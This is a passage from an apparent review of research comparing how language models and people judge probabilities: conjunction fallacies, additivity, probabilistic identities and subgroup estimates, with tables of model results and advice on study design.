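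For each sketch, Jhang subtracted the probability of the less likely statement from that of the conjunction. A positive difference is a conjunction fallacy. The table gives the average differences in percentage points.

| Model | Asked separately | Asked jointly | Effect of asking separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.4 | −3.9 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.5 | −3.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.1 | −3.3 | 3.4 |
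| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | −1.1 | −4.5 | 3.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.6 | −7.8 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | −2.8 | 15.8 |

When asked the questions separately, the open models GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-8B both committed the conjunction fallacy, as people do in the Linda problem. Adding a detail that fit the sketch raised the probability given by Qwen3-8B, a small model that answered without reasoning first, by 13 points on average. Jhang wrote the sketches for this study, so the models can't have been repeating a familiar answer.

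The other models no longer make this error on average. Jhang had predicted that they would rate the conjunction above the less likely statement, but the results did not support this for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or either setting of Gemini. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% chance that Tomasz is both a truck driver and a member of a birdwatching club.

A model can break the rule on some sketches and still have an average below zero. Gemini's average at the low setting was slightly positive, so it must have committed the fallacy on at least one sketch. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 must have done so too, because their confidence intervals extend just above zero. Jhang calculated these intervals by repeatedly drawing samples from the 20 sketches, and a sample can have a positive average only if some of its sketches are positive.

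Occasional fallacies are unsurprising, because models often change their answers slightly when asked again. When Jhang repeated some of these questions, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same number in 26 of 48 cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 17 and GPT-OSS-120B in only 11, although GPT-OSS-120B had almost always repeated its answers to Andrews and Sarkar's questions about stock returns. If a model's estimates for a statement and a conjunction are only a point or two apart, this variation will sometimes reverse their order.

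Random variation can't explain the last column of the table, however, because it would raise the difference as often as it lowered it. Something else makes conjunctions seem more probable when a model judges them on their own. GPT-6.1 Sol left an average of 3.9 points in the joint version, but only 1.4 in the separate version, for the possibility that the less likely statement is true and the fitting one false, for example that Tomasz is a truck driver who does not belong to a birdwatching club. This shift is too small to produce a fallacy on average, but it is in the same direction as the large shifts in the two open models.

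Jhang set 5 points in advance as the smallest difference of practical interest. The effect was reliably above zero but below 5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini. It was much larger for the two open models, and although those figures were not part of the planned tests, their confidence intervals also lie well above zero. The experiment doesn't show why joint questions help. The model may use the fact that one statement includes another, or it may adjust each number to fit those it has just written.

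In another version, each model gave five weighted estimates for the same statement, and Jhang averaged them using those weights. This did not reliably change the conjunction results, whether the questions were asked separately or together. Five estimates for one question still give the model nothing to compare the conjunction with.

People gain less from seeing the statements together. In the original Linda experiments, people who judged the conjunction and "bank teller" side by side made the error about as often as those who saw the statements scattered among others. In the heart-attack survey, joint questions helped people more, when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55. The joint version for models resembles the survey more than the Linda problem, since models must give a number for every component. Comparing GPT-OSS-120B's joint answers with people's choices about Linda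 would therefore exaggerate the difference between the model and people.

Asking a model about several options together can make its answers more coherent without making them more accurate. Jhang tested this on problems with three mutually exclusive options, each with a correct probability, using Qwen3-8B and three models not in the earlier comparison (Gemma 4, Nemotron 3.5 and Spark X2.6). The models gave probabilities for all three options together, with or without an instruction to make the probabilities sum to 100%, or for each option in a separate session. Jhang then rescaled every set of answers to sum to 100%.

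| | Average total before rescaling | Average error before rescaling | Average error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, told to sum to 100% | 102.6% | 9.1 points | 8.7 points |
| Joint, no such instruction | 101.1% | 7.6 points | 7.4 points |
| Separate | 100.3% | 8.4 points | 7.0 points |

The instruction to be coherent made the models less accurate. After rescaling, separate answers were at least as accurate as joint ones, though their small difference from joint answers without the instruction could easily be chance. Rescaling reduced the error of separate answers by about a sixth, so many individual totals must have missed 100%, some above and some below, even though the average total was 100.3%.

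## Language models on additivity and probabilistic identities

A model can obey the conjunction rule and still give probabilities that don't sum as they should. Zhu and Griffiths tested language models on the eight probabilistic identities that Costello and Watts had used with people. The models' errors had the same form as people's and grew with the surplus of positive over negative terms.

### The first test with the eight identities

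Zhu and Griffiths tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a small and a large version of Meta's LLaMA-2. All four are now obsolete. The questions covered 24 pairs of events. Twelve pairs described the weather on a random day in England in 2025, including the pair "normal" and "typical", which Zhu, Sanborn and Chater had used with people. The other twelve were political, economic or technical, such as Britain leaving the European Union by 2025 and Greece doing so. Zhu and Griffiths told the models to reply with only a number between 0 and 1. They ran every model at temperatures of zero and one, and asked each question five times at temperature one.

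The link between error and the balance of positive and negative terms appeared in all four language models. In both families, the larger model had smaller errors. This fits the noise model if larger language models misread less often, and it fits the Bayesian sampler if they draw more samples.

The repeated answers varied most when their average was near one half and least when it was near 0 or 1, the same upside-down U as in people. Part of this shape is unavoidable, because answers between 0 and 1 with an average of m can't have a variance above m(1 − m), which is 0.25 for an average of 0.50 but only 0.0475 for an average of 0.05. The ends of the curve therefore have to be low, and only its height in the middle is informative. Five answers per question also give only a rough estimate of variance. But the curve does rule out the trivial explanation that a model answered 50% to everything,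 since that would reproduce the term-balance pattern but produce no curve.

Zhu and Griffiths accept that these results don't distinguish the noise model from the Bayesian sampler. They prefer the sampler because of a theoretical argument about how language models learn.

### Is predicting the next word a form of Bayesian inference?

The argument starts from a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a system learns to predict the next entry in lists of rainy and dry days, where the order of the days within a list carries no information. Statisticians call such lists exchangeable. The theorem shows that a coherent predictor will behave as if each list had its own unknown rate of rain, θ. Its predictions will match those of a system that starts with a prior over θ, updates it on the days so far, and averages over the rates that remain plausible. With a uniform prior and three rainy days out of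 ten, it predicts rain with a probability of (3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or one third. This is the Bayesian sampler's formula with ten samples and β = 1. A system that predicts well will produce these numbers even if it doesn't store θ anywhere.

Zhu and Griffiths apply the same reasoning to a probability question. The prompt takes the place of the days so far, and the number that the model writes takes the place of the next day:

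p(answer | prompt) = ∫ p(answer | θ) p(θ | prompt) dθ.

Here θ is the underlying probability of the event in the question. They assume that a model with a given θ always writes that θ, so its most likely answer is the most plausible value of θ given the prompt. They then approximate this most plausible value (the mode) by the average value (the mean), which gives

answer ≈ ∫ θ p(θ | prompt) dθ.

The Bayesian sampler's judgments have the same form, an estimate combined with a prior.

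Exchangeability is the first doubtful step. "Rainy and not cold" contains the same words as "cold and not rainy" but describes a different event. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that the condition may not strictly hold for tokens, and suggest that it may be a useful approximation at the level of meaning. Even if it holds at that level, the theorem guarantees only that some hidden quantity θ exists. For a list of days, θ is the rate of rain. For English text, it might be the topic or the writer's style, and the theorem doesn't imply that it is the probability that Greece leaves the European Union.

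Later tests have produced evidence against the assumption of truthful report. The 960 written probabilities that Li and colleagues collected from Qwen3.8-27B took only eight different values, and a model that wrote down its θ would presumably use more. Qwen's written and token probabilities also violated complementarity in opposite directions, so at least one of them can't be a faithful report.

The step from mode to mean causes the most trouble, because it introduces the very effect that the argument is supposed to explain. If S of N samples contain the event, the two values are

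mean = (S + β) / (N + 2β) and mode = (S + β − 1) / (N + 2β − 2).

With β = 1, the mode is S/N, which is not pulled towards one half. Two hits in eight samples give a mode of 0.25 and a mean of 0.30. With the β of 0.27 that Zhu, Sanborn and Chater estimated from everyday language, the mode is 0.19, which is further from one half than the sample proportion. On this argument, a model at a temperature of zero, which takes the most likely token, should therefore show little or no human-like error. Zhu and Griffiths report less shrinkage at lower temperatures, which is a change in the predicted direction.

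At a temperature of one, the average answer would be the mean, which removes this problem but creates another. In the Bayesian sampler, answers vary because the person draws new samples each time. A language model receives the same prompt each time, so under the argument its answers vary because each is a draw from the plausible values of θ. For an event that never occurs in any sample, with N = 8 and β = 1, the Bayesian sampler answers 0.10 every time, while draws from the plausible values would average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.09. The argument therefore leads to a different curve from that of the Bayesian sampler, which it is meant to support.

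Bayesian inference also doesn't produce incoherence by itself. The Bayesian sampler breaks the identities only because it applies the same generic prior to each question separately, and nothing in the argument explains why learning to predict text should lead a model to do that.

Zhu and Griffiths offer their account as a conjecture, and it works better as an analogy than as an explanation. But they conclude that the human-like pattern is probably inherent in models that predict the next word. If so, later models should show it too.

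### Three labels that exclude each other

The clearest test comes from Li and colleagues, who asked systems about 160 items with three possible labels each. For 100 items, the question was whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the other 60, it was whether a medical study supports a positive, negative or inconclusive answer. For each label X, the systems judged "the label is X", "the label is not X" and "the label is either Y or Z". Exactly one label applies to each item, so coherent answers must average one third for "the label is X" and two thirds for each of the other two statements, whichever labels are correct.

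| Statement | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, token probability | Qwen3.8-27B, verbalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| The label is not X | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| The label is either Y or Z | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |

#### Jev

Jev's probabilities for the three labels are subadditive, as people's are. They sum to 1.14 on average and exceeded one on 159 of the 160 items. A constant pull towards one half raises an average of one third by d/3 and lowers an average of two thirds by the same amount. The first row implies a d of 0.14 and the third row a d of 0.13, so these two kinds of question fit the formula well. The negations fit less well, averaging 0.67 when they should have averaged about 0.62, like the disjunctions. This is mainly because of the sentence pairs, where negations were 0.03 too high. On the medical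 items they were 0.03 too low, which is the direction a pull would predict but a smaller shift than the formula requires.

A constant pull towards 0.5 fits Jev's individual answers worse than its averages. With d at 0.14, no average answer could be below 0.14 or above 0.86. Yet Jev gave some single labels probabilities within 0.1 of 0 or 1, and its answers changed by only 0.012 on average when Li and colleagues repeated a question. When Jev's probability for a label was between 0.3 and 0.7, the probabilities for the label and its negation summed to 1.13 on average. When the label's probability was within 0.1 of 0 or 1, the average sum was 1.01. A constant pull would give a sum of one in both cases. Jev's answers seem instead to lean towards "yes" when it is uncertain.

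#### Qwen3.8-27B

Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities for the three labels sum to only 0.71, the opposite of subadditivity. All three averages in its token column are between 65% and 75% of the coherent value, which resembles a pull towards zero rather than one half. The token probabilities averaged 0.11 for "entailment", which means that the second sentence follows from the first, and 0.42 for its negation. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation.

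Multiplying every coherent probability by 0.7 leaves all eight identities equal to zero, so they can't be used to detect an error of this kind. It can be detected by testing complementarity, since the probabilities of an event and its complement would sum to 0.7 instead of 1.

Qwen3.8-27B is a next-word predictor, so its token probabilities count against the idea that all such models share the human pattern. This test isn't decisive, because Zhu and Griffiths used written answers. Qwen3.8-27B's written probabilities for the three labels sum to about 1.03, but those for the negated labels average above two thirds, and a pull towards one half would have lowered them. Other written answers can sum to less than 100%. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) report that the percentages given to "unlikely" and "likely" sum to about 96 across 19 models and to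 85 in people.

#### Unpacking

"Not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event, so Li and colleagues could also test for an unpacking effect. Support theory predicts that "either Y or Z" will seem at least as likely as "not X", because it lists the cases. Both systems gave it a lower probability, by 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities. Listing cases can also lower people's probability judgments, but usually when the cases are atypical. Every question here defined all three labels, so a list could hardly bring a forgotten case to mind, which made this a hard test for the theory.

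Separate judgments of Y and Z summed to more than the judgment of "either Y or Z", by 0.137 for Jev and 0.041 for Qwen3.8-27B. Both systems therefore fit the 1997 theory's inequality about separate judgments but not its inequality about lists. People's judgments show roughly the same pattern.

#### Choosing from a list

When Jev chooses from a list of options, its probabilities sum to one by design, but they can still disagree with the probabilities it gives when the options are grouped differently. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, gave 2,500 short texts to Jev and to Laya, a small open model for the same kind of task. Each system chose a broad category for the text, such as banking, and separately chose among all the specific labels within the categories. Joy then added up the probabilities of the specific labels in each category and measured how much probability would have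 to move for these totals to match the broad-category probabilities. Depending on the dataset, this was 22% to 35% for Jev and 42% to 69% for Laya.

Some of Laya's disagreement comes from its software, which flattens the probabilities when there are two to five options and sharpens them when there are more than ten, so the same evidence produces different confidence in short and long lists. The disagreement doesn't show which answer to trust. On a dataset with 150 kinds of request in ten categories, going through the categories lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3.

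### Counting stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar's questions about stock returns put an upper limit on any constant pull. They divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked models for the probabilities of 14 events, the four ranges and their combinations. Under a constant pull, the probabilities of the four ranges sum to 1 + 2d. Suppose a bettor sold the model, at the model's own prices, a ticket for each range paying 25 cents if the return fell in that range. The bettor would gain d/2 per dollar of stake whatever the return. The largest guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.002 per dollar, so its d can't be above about 0.004. The Dublin students' d was about 0.25. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, allowed a profit of 0.199, which is consistent with a d of up to 0.40 but doesn't show that a pull caused the incoherence.

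The size of the errors depends on the questions. In Jhang's character sketches, GPT-OSS-120B judged conjunctions almost 10 points more probable than their less likely component. For the stock questions, the prompt listed the previous 60 daily returns, so the same model could answer by counting.

One example suggests that the errors come from counting. In a particularly incoherent set of answers, two neighbouring ranges got 0.4000 and 0.3833, while the two together got 0.8167. The parts sum to less than the whole, which a constant pull can't produce. But the three answers equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, so the model had probably counted the listed returns and miscounted at least once. This is close to Costello and Watts's idea that records are coherent but counting is faulty, except that the mistakes here aren't random, since GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its answers. Two changes to the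 prompt also suggest that counting is the problem, since GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when given the correct counts and less coherent when told to do the counting.

Irrelevant remarks also increased the errors, in some cases about tenfold. "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a guess of "around 70%" from someone who admitted to not being an expert were among the most harmful. Asking about all 14 events in one response removed nearly all the incoherence. Asking about an event together with its opposite also helped, but pairing events that were neither opposites nor contained in one another increased the incoherence. The benefit therefore seems to come from seeing events whose probabilities closely constrain each other, not from answering several questions at once. Jev did not improve even when it saw all ten of Li and colleagues' questions in one request. Its answers changed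 no more than when a single question was repeated.

### The law of total probability

The law of total probability links the probability of ice to its probabilities on days with and without frost. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) used this law to test seven recent models on cases where they had to infer a hidden fact, such as whether a source was careful, from evidence in the prompt. In one case, three news sources with different track records reported on whether a textile plant would close. The correct probability that one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, was careful is 0.258. The plant's chance of closing is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

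Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call, then compared the model's direct estimate of the overall probability with the one calculated from its other estimates. The difference is in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which gives more weight to small changes near 0 and 1. Near 50%, a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

#### Unstable answers and inconsistent ones

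A gap between the two answers may come from inconsistent judgments or from answers that change with the wording. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to find out which. If the gaps in one case are +0.3, −0.4 and +0.1, they average zero, and the model's answers only vary with the wording. If they are +0.3, +0.4 and +0.2, the inconsistency persists in all three wordings.

An average over three wordings still contains chance variation, equal to a third of the variance between wordings. Potash therefore squared each case's average gap, averaged the squares, subtracted a third of the wording variance, and took the square root. A noisy but coherent model should score about zero on this measure.

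| Model | Average size of gap | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence | Average direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | +0.08 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | +0.05 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | −0.11 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | +0.14 |

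A positive direction means the direct answer was higher than the rebuilt one. Persistent incoherence was reliably above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 83 comparisons per model, and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 extends from 0 to 0.14.

Gemini and GLM look equally incoherent in the first column, but GLM's gaps mostly come from changes in wording, so averaging its answers over several wordings should help. Gemini's gaps remain after averaging, and a fixed correction wouldn't remove them because they differ from case to case.

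#### Does a constant pull explain the gaps?

As with ice and frost, the original noise model predicts no persistent gap, but the Bayesian sampler does. For a hidden fact with two possible states, the direct answer minus the rebuilt one should average

2d(1 − 2d) × (the overall probability − the plain average of the two conditional probabilities).

If d is 0.1, the direct answer for the textile plant would be 0.346 and the rebuilt one 0.335, a gap of about 0.05 in log-odds. The sign of the gap depends on the case, so a constant pull is compatible with errors that differ between cases. But on any one case, the sign should be the same for all models with similar underlying probabilities.

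That prediction fails on a set of invented claims, each combining several linked statements that must all be true. In the version that described the evidence in words instead of numbers, DeepSeek's direct answers averaged 0.19 above its rebuilt ones, while Gemini's averaged 0.32 below. Overestimating conjunctions would produce a gap in DeepSeek's direction but not in Gemini's. The gaps were also much too large for a moderate pull, with an average size of 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, the latter equal to almost 20 percentage points near 50%.

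The gaps nearly vanished when the prompt gave every number and the problem had a simple structure. No model had an average gap above 0.055 on these cases, presumably because the models calculated the answers. Longer reasoning made no clear difference to coherence. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900. A model's answers were no more coherent when it reasoned for longer about one wording of a question than another.

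Direct answers tended to be less accurate when the gap between the direct and rebuilt answers was larger. Within each model, the correlation between the size of the gap and the error of the direct answer was between 0.40 and 0.62. Some of this correlation is automatic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The gap doesn't show which answer is wrong, and the rebuilt answer was more accurate than the direct one in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

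### Estimates built from subgroups

Combining estimates for the parts works better when a model has better information about the parts than about the whole. Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, repeatedly split a population in two, asked models about the subgroups, and averaged the estimates, weighting each by the subgroup's share of the population. A coherent model's estimate for all adults should equal the weighted average of its estimates for men and women, and should stay the same if each group is split again by age. Violations were widespread across topics and models. When the models answered as people of a given description, the estimates built from smaller groups were often closer to human data than the direct estimates for the whole population. Wolf and colleagues call this the macro fallacy. The models apparently have information about the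 subgroups that they don't fully use when asked about everyone.

*Same Place, Different Answer* (Shah, Joshi and Joshi, 2026) offers an explanation for a similar effect in population counts. American census tracts are divided into smaller areas called block groups, so a tract's population is the sum of its block groups' populations. Shah and colleagues asked models to estimate the populations of 300 tracts around Chicago and their 964 block groups, one area at a time, and averaged three runs. The table shows how far the sum of a model's block group estimates typically was from its estimate for the tract.

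| Block groups in the tract | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −17% | −27% | −29% |
| 2 | −2% | −12% | −7% |
| 3 | +9% | +1% | +10% |
| 4 | +21% | +11% | +8% |
| 5 | +29% | +16% | +30% |
| 6 or 7 | +37% | +24% | +44% |

Shrinkage towards a typical size would produce this pattern. Suppose a model answered 1,300 for every block group and 3,500 for every tract. Two block groups would add up to 2,600, less than their tract, and four would add up to 5,200, more than their tract. The models' actual answers varied more, but in an earlier sample of 30 tracts, a tenfold difference between block groups became only fourfold in GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates. The most direct evidence is in the first row of the table, where each tract has a single block group covering the same area. The models still gave a smaller population when the prompt called that area a block group.

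As with probabilities, each extra part adds its own pull to the total. But the language models' estimates move towards whatever is typical of that kind of area, while the models of human judgment assume a pull towards one half for every event. Shrinkage isn't a sign of human-like thinking, since Shah and colleagues found much the same pattern in simple regression formulas that estimated one area at a time. Any method that shrinks its estimates of the parts and the whole separately is likely to produce parts that don't add up to the whole.

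These errors can be used to improve the estimates. In the 30-tract sample, Shah and colleagues averaged each tract's direct estimate with the sum of the estimates for its block groups, which reduced the typical error for tracts in all nine combinations of model and reasoning setting. More reasoning did not make GPT-6.1 Sol more coherent. Asking for a tract and its block groups together made the numbers add up, mostly because the models chose a total and divided it, but the block-group estimates usually became less accurate.

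### Recovering coherent probabilities from inside a model

A model's written answers might be less coherent than the information it computes them from. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, looked for better probabilities in embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They gave Gemma-2-9b, a small, old open model, questions about dice with known answers, such as the chance of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die, and took the embedding of each question's last token. They paired each question with one about the opposite event.

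They trained a second network to compress each embedding to ten numbers and then reconstruct it. They also trained the network to produce the embedding of the opposite event by reversing the sign of the first number and leaving the other nine unchanged. This should push the first number towards representing log-odds, because reversing the sign of log-odds turns a probability into its complement. For example, the log-odds of 0.80 are 1.39, and those of 0.20 are −1.39. They did not train the network on the correct probabilities or Gemma's written answers.

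The table gives the results for 480 new questions and their opposites.

| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | Correlation with the correct probability | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's written answers | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Written answers, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the sign-reversal step | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |

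The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the written ones, and the sign-reversal step was essential. But dividing each pair of written answers by its sum worked at least as well and needs no access to the model's internals. The one disadvantage of this method is that it requires answers to both questions, whereas the trained network can estimate a probability from one embedding.

The recovered probabilities were no more accurate than the written ones, and the two correlated at 0.90, which gives little evidence that Gemma's internal probabilities were better than the ones it wrote. A simple linear formula trained on the correct answers was almost perfect on the training questions, but on new questions its estimates had a slightly negative correlation with the truth.

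The training method also pulls the recovered log-odds towards zero, and so the probabilities towards one half. This brings the probabilities of an event and its opposite closer to summing to one without adding any information about the event, so complementarity is a weak test of these probabilities. Identities with surplus positive terms would expose the pull, but they require questions about combined events, which Zhu and colleagues leave to future work.

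## How to compare people and models on the same questions

Imannezhad and colleagues asked people and GPT-5 the same election questions, but GPT-5 was playing a persona and could see its seven most recent answers. Zhu and Griffiths tested models on the probability identities that Costello and Watts used with people, but mostly with different events. A fairer study would give people and several models new questions with the same wording, asking them both one at a time and together.

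Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to decide what they want to claim before they design a study. Describing how a model behaves takes the least evidence, claiming that its answers match those of a human population takes more, and claiming that it works as people do takes the most.

### Choosing the questions

The questions should be new to the models. Lin cites a test of whether models can track what someone else believes, in which GPT-4 got 97.5% right when an object was in a box and 0% when it was on the box. Zhu and Griffiths's 24 pairs of events are a poor choice today because the paper prints them in full. Half of the pairs use most of the everyday words for weather, which leaves few for new pairs, and the other half concern what will have happened by 2025.

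Raw data from household surveys would be a better source. A researcher could ask, for example, how likely a randomly chosen household is to own a dog, to have a garden, or both. The data give the true frequency of every combination, and few of these figures are likely to be in print. The true frequencies matter because the identities alone can't show whether someone is responding to the events. Of 24 pairs, perhaps 16 could come from surveys and eight from events in the coming year, whose outcomes nobody can remember or look up.

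The pairs should differ in how probable the events are and how closely they are linked. Jhang wrote five pairs in which one event makes the other more likely, five in which it makes the other less likely, and five in which the events are unrelated. Potash kept the main probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, because answers near 0 or 1 will almost certainly be coherent. Some pairs should also contain closely linked events that are either both rare or both common, because the test of conditional probabilities requires such pairs.

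For rain and cold, the full set of questions would be:

| Type | Events to judge |
|---|---|
| Single | rain; no rain; cold; no cold |
| "And" | rain and cold; rain and not cold; cold and not rain; neither |
| "Or" | rain or cold; rain or not cold; cold or not rain |
| "If" | rain if it is cold; rain if it is not cold; cold if it rains; cold if it does not rain |

These 15 questions cover the conjunction and disjunction rules, complementarity, additivity, all eight identities and the law of total probability. With 24 pairs, there are 360 questions in total. Some of the "or" questions are awkward. None of the models Zhu and colleagues tested fitted people's answers to questions about near-synonyms, such as "icy or not frosty", though the fit was better for loosely related events.

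### Asking people

Few people would answer 360 questions carefully. In Zhu and colleagues' second experiment, people answered 60 questions three times in 30 minutes. At that rate, each person could judge four of the 24 pairs, with the questions in a new random order each round. Six groups of 40 people would cover all the pairs.

People in these groups might still remember their answers to related questions. A second sample should therefore answer only one question about each pair, which is the closest equivalent to asking a model in separate sessions. A third sample should see all 15 questions about a pair on one page, to match joint elicitation.

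### Asking models

Each model should answer the questions both separately and jointly, with all 15 questions about a pair in one joint response. Jhang points out that in joint elicitation the model both sees how the statements are related and produces its answers together. A third version could separate these effects by showing all 15 questions but asking for an answer to only one. If the conjunction fallacy disappeared in this version, seeing the related statements would be enough to remove it. If it disappeared only in the joint version, the model would probably be adjusting each number to fit the ones it had already written.

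The main measure should be the number the model writes, since people also give a number. Token probabilities can be a second measure for models that provide them, but researchers should not make them the main measure after seeing the results, because the two measures can err in opposite directions.

The reasoning setting also needs to be held constant, but the same label can mean very different amounts of reasoning in different models. In Potash's study, GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 reasoning tokens per answer at its medium setting, while Grok 4.7 used 7,200 at its low one. Running each model at its lowest and highest settings and reporting the tokens used would be more informative than matching labels.

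Temperature should be set to one wherever the service allows it, because the spread of repeated answers is part of what the study measures. Lin explains that even at zero, answers can vary because of small differences in computation and unannounced updates to the model. Some software saves a reply and returns it whenever the same prompt is repeated, which would make a model look perfectly consistent. The researcher should turn off any such feature and record the exact model version and date.

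#### Several wordings

A result that depends on one phrasing is weak evidence of how a model judges probability. Potash used three openings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". With five repeats of each wording, 360 questions require 5,400 calls per model and setting. This is affordable, since none of Potash's runs of about 1,600 to 1,900 prompts cost more than $70. Each person should see only one wording, so that differences between their three rounds are not due to the phrasing.

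Studies should test the different wordings in mixed order over the same period. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), nine models answered one version of a prompt in April and another in late June. The paper acknowledges that this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the wording, because the services running the models may have changed in between.

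### Personas, visible answers and repeated calls

Researchers often ask a model to answer as a particular kind of person. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes the usual prompt, which combines a description of a participant, the material to judge and a questionnaire. The answers measure the model's prediction of how such a person would respond, which may differ from its own judgment. A model with coherent probabilities might add errors by imitating human mistakes. The main comparison should therefore give the model no persona.

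Personas also don't turn one model into a varied sample. According to *Representation Without Control* (2026), models' answers tend to be too alike across personas, so they understate how much people differ. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) tested 13 small open models and found that rewording the prompt without changing its meaning usually shifted the answers more than the baseline persona did. Researchers who use one wording and many personas could easily mistake an effect of the wording for a difference between kinds of people.

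A different problem arises when a model can see its earlier answers, because it can then pass the test of complementarity by subtracting an earlier answer from 100%, as GPT-5 could. People also remember some of their answers, but we don't know how many, so showing a model a fixed number of its most recent answers doesn't reproduce their memory. It is better to test the model both with no earlier answers visible and with all of them visible, and to see whether people's results fall in between.

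Repeated calls to a model all come from the same network with the same training, so they are not equivalent to answers from different people. An earlier paper by Lin, *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), accepts that fresh calls with the same prompt may be independent draws from one model's possible answers. But treating those calls as separate participants is called pseudoreplication. Lin compares it to having one person read 40 sentences and counting that person as 40 readers. Suppose a model answers a question 1,000 times and its answers have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The standard error of the average is only 0.16 points, but that precision applies only to this model and this prompt.

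A study of six models can therefore describe those six, but it is weak evidence about language models in general. Its results may generalise better to other questions if the 24 pairs are a fair sample of a clearly defined kind of event.

### Four simulated respondents

Before collecting data, the researcher should check that the planned measures can distinguish different ways of answering. The samplr package by Castillo and colleagues includes functions that calculate the identities and simulate the Bayesian sampler. Four simple respondents to the weather questions illustrate the main difficulty. One is coherent, one always answers 50%, one shrinks every probability towards one half with d = 0.1, and one answers both "and" and "or" questions with the plain average of the two single probabilities.

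| | Coherent | Always 50% | Shrinking, d = 0.1 | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Cold | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Rain and cold | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Rain or cold | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Rain and not cold | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Cold and not rain | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| **Measures** | | | | |
| Rain + no rain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
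| Balanced identities (Z1, Z2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One surplus term (Z3 to Z6) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Two surplus terms (Z7, Z8) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Slope of error on term balance | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Conjunction fallacy | none | none | none | single |
| Disjunction fallacy | none | none | none | single |
| Cold minus rain (truly 0.10) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Complementarity and the balanced identities don't distinguish any of the four respondents from the others. The slope distinguishes the coherent respondent from the other three, but it is the same for the one who averages and the one who always answers 50%. Fallacies identify the one who averages, and the difference between the estimates for cold and rain identifies the one who always answers 50%.

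The most useful check uses both the slope and the response to events with known frequencies. If every judgment moves towards one half, a slope of d should come with a response of 1 − 2d. The shrinking respondent has a slope of 0.1 and gives judgments 0.08 apart when the true difference is 0.10, which is a response of 80%, as expected. The averager has a slope of 0.5, which would imply no response, yet its judgments show the whole difference. Real data will be less clear, because people who don't know the frequencies will also respond to them weakly.

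Random variation makes fallacy rates harder to interpret. Suppose each judgment varies around the value in the table with a standard deviation of 0.10. "Rain and cold" would then be judged more likely than "rain" 24% of the time by the coherent respondent, 29% by the shrinking one, 50% by the one whose answers average 50%, and 64% by the averager. The researcher should therefore calculate the fallacy rate twice, once from single answers and once from each respondent's average over the repeats. Fallacies that disappear in the averages probably came from random variation.

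### Analysing the answers

The first step is to calculate each identity's deviation from its required value, then average both the signed and the absolute deviations, because opposite errors cancel in the signed average.

#### The slope

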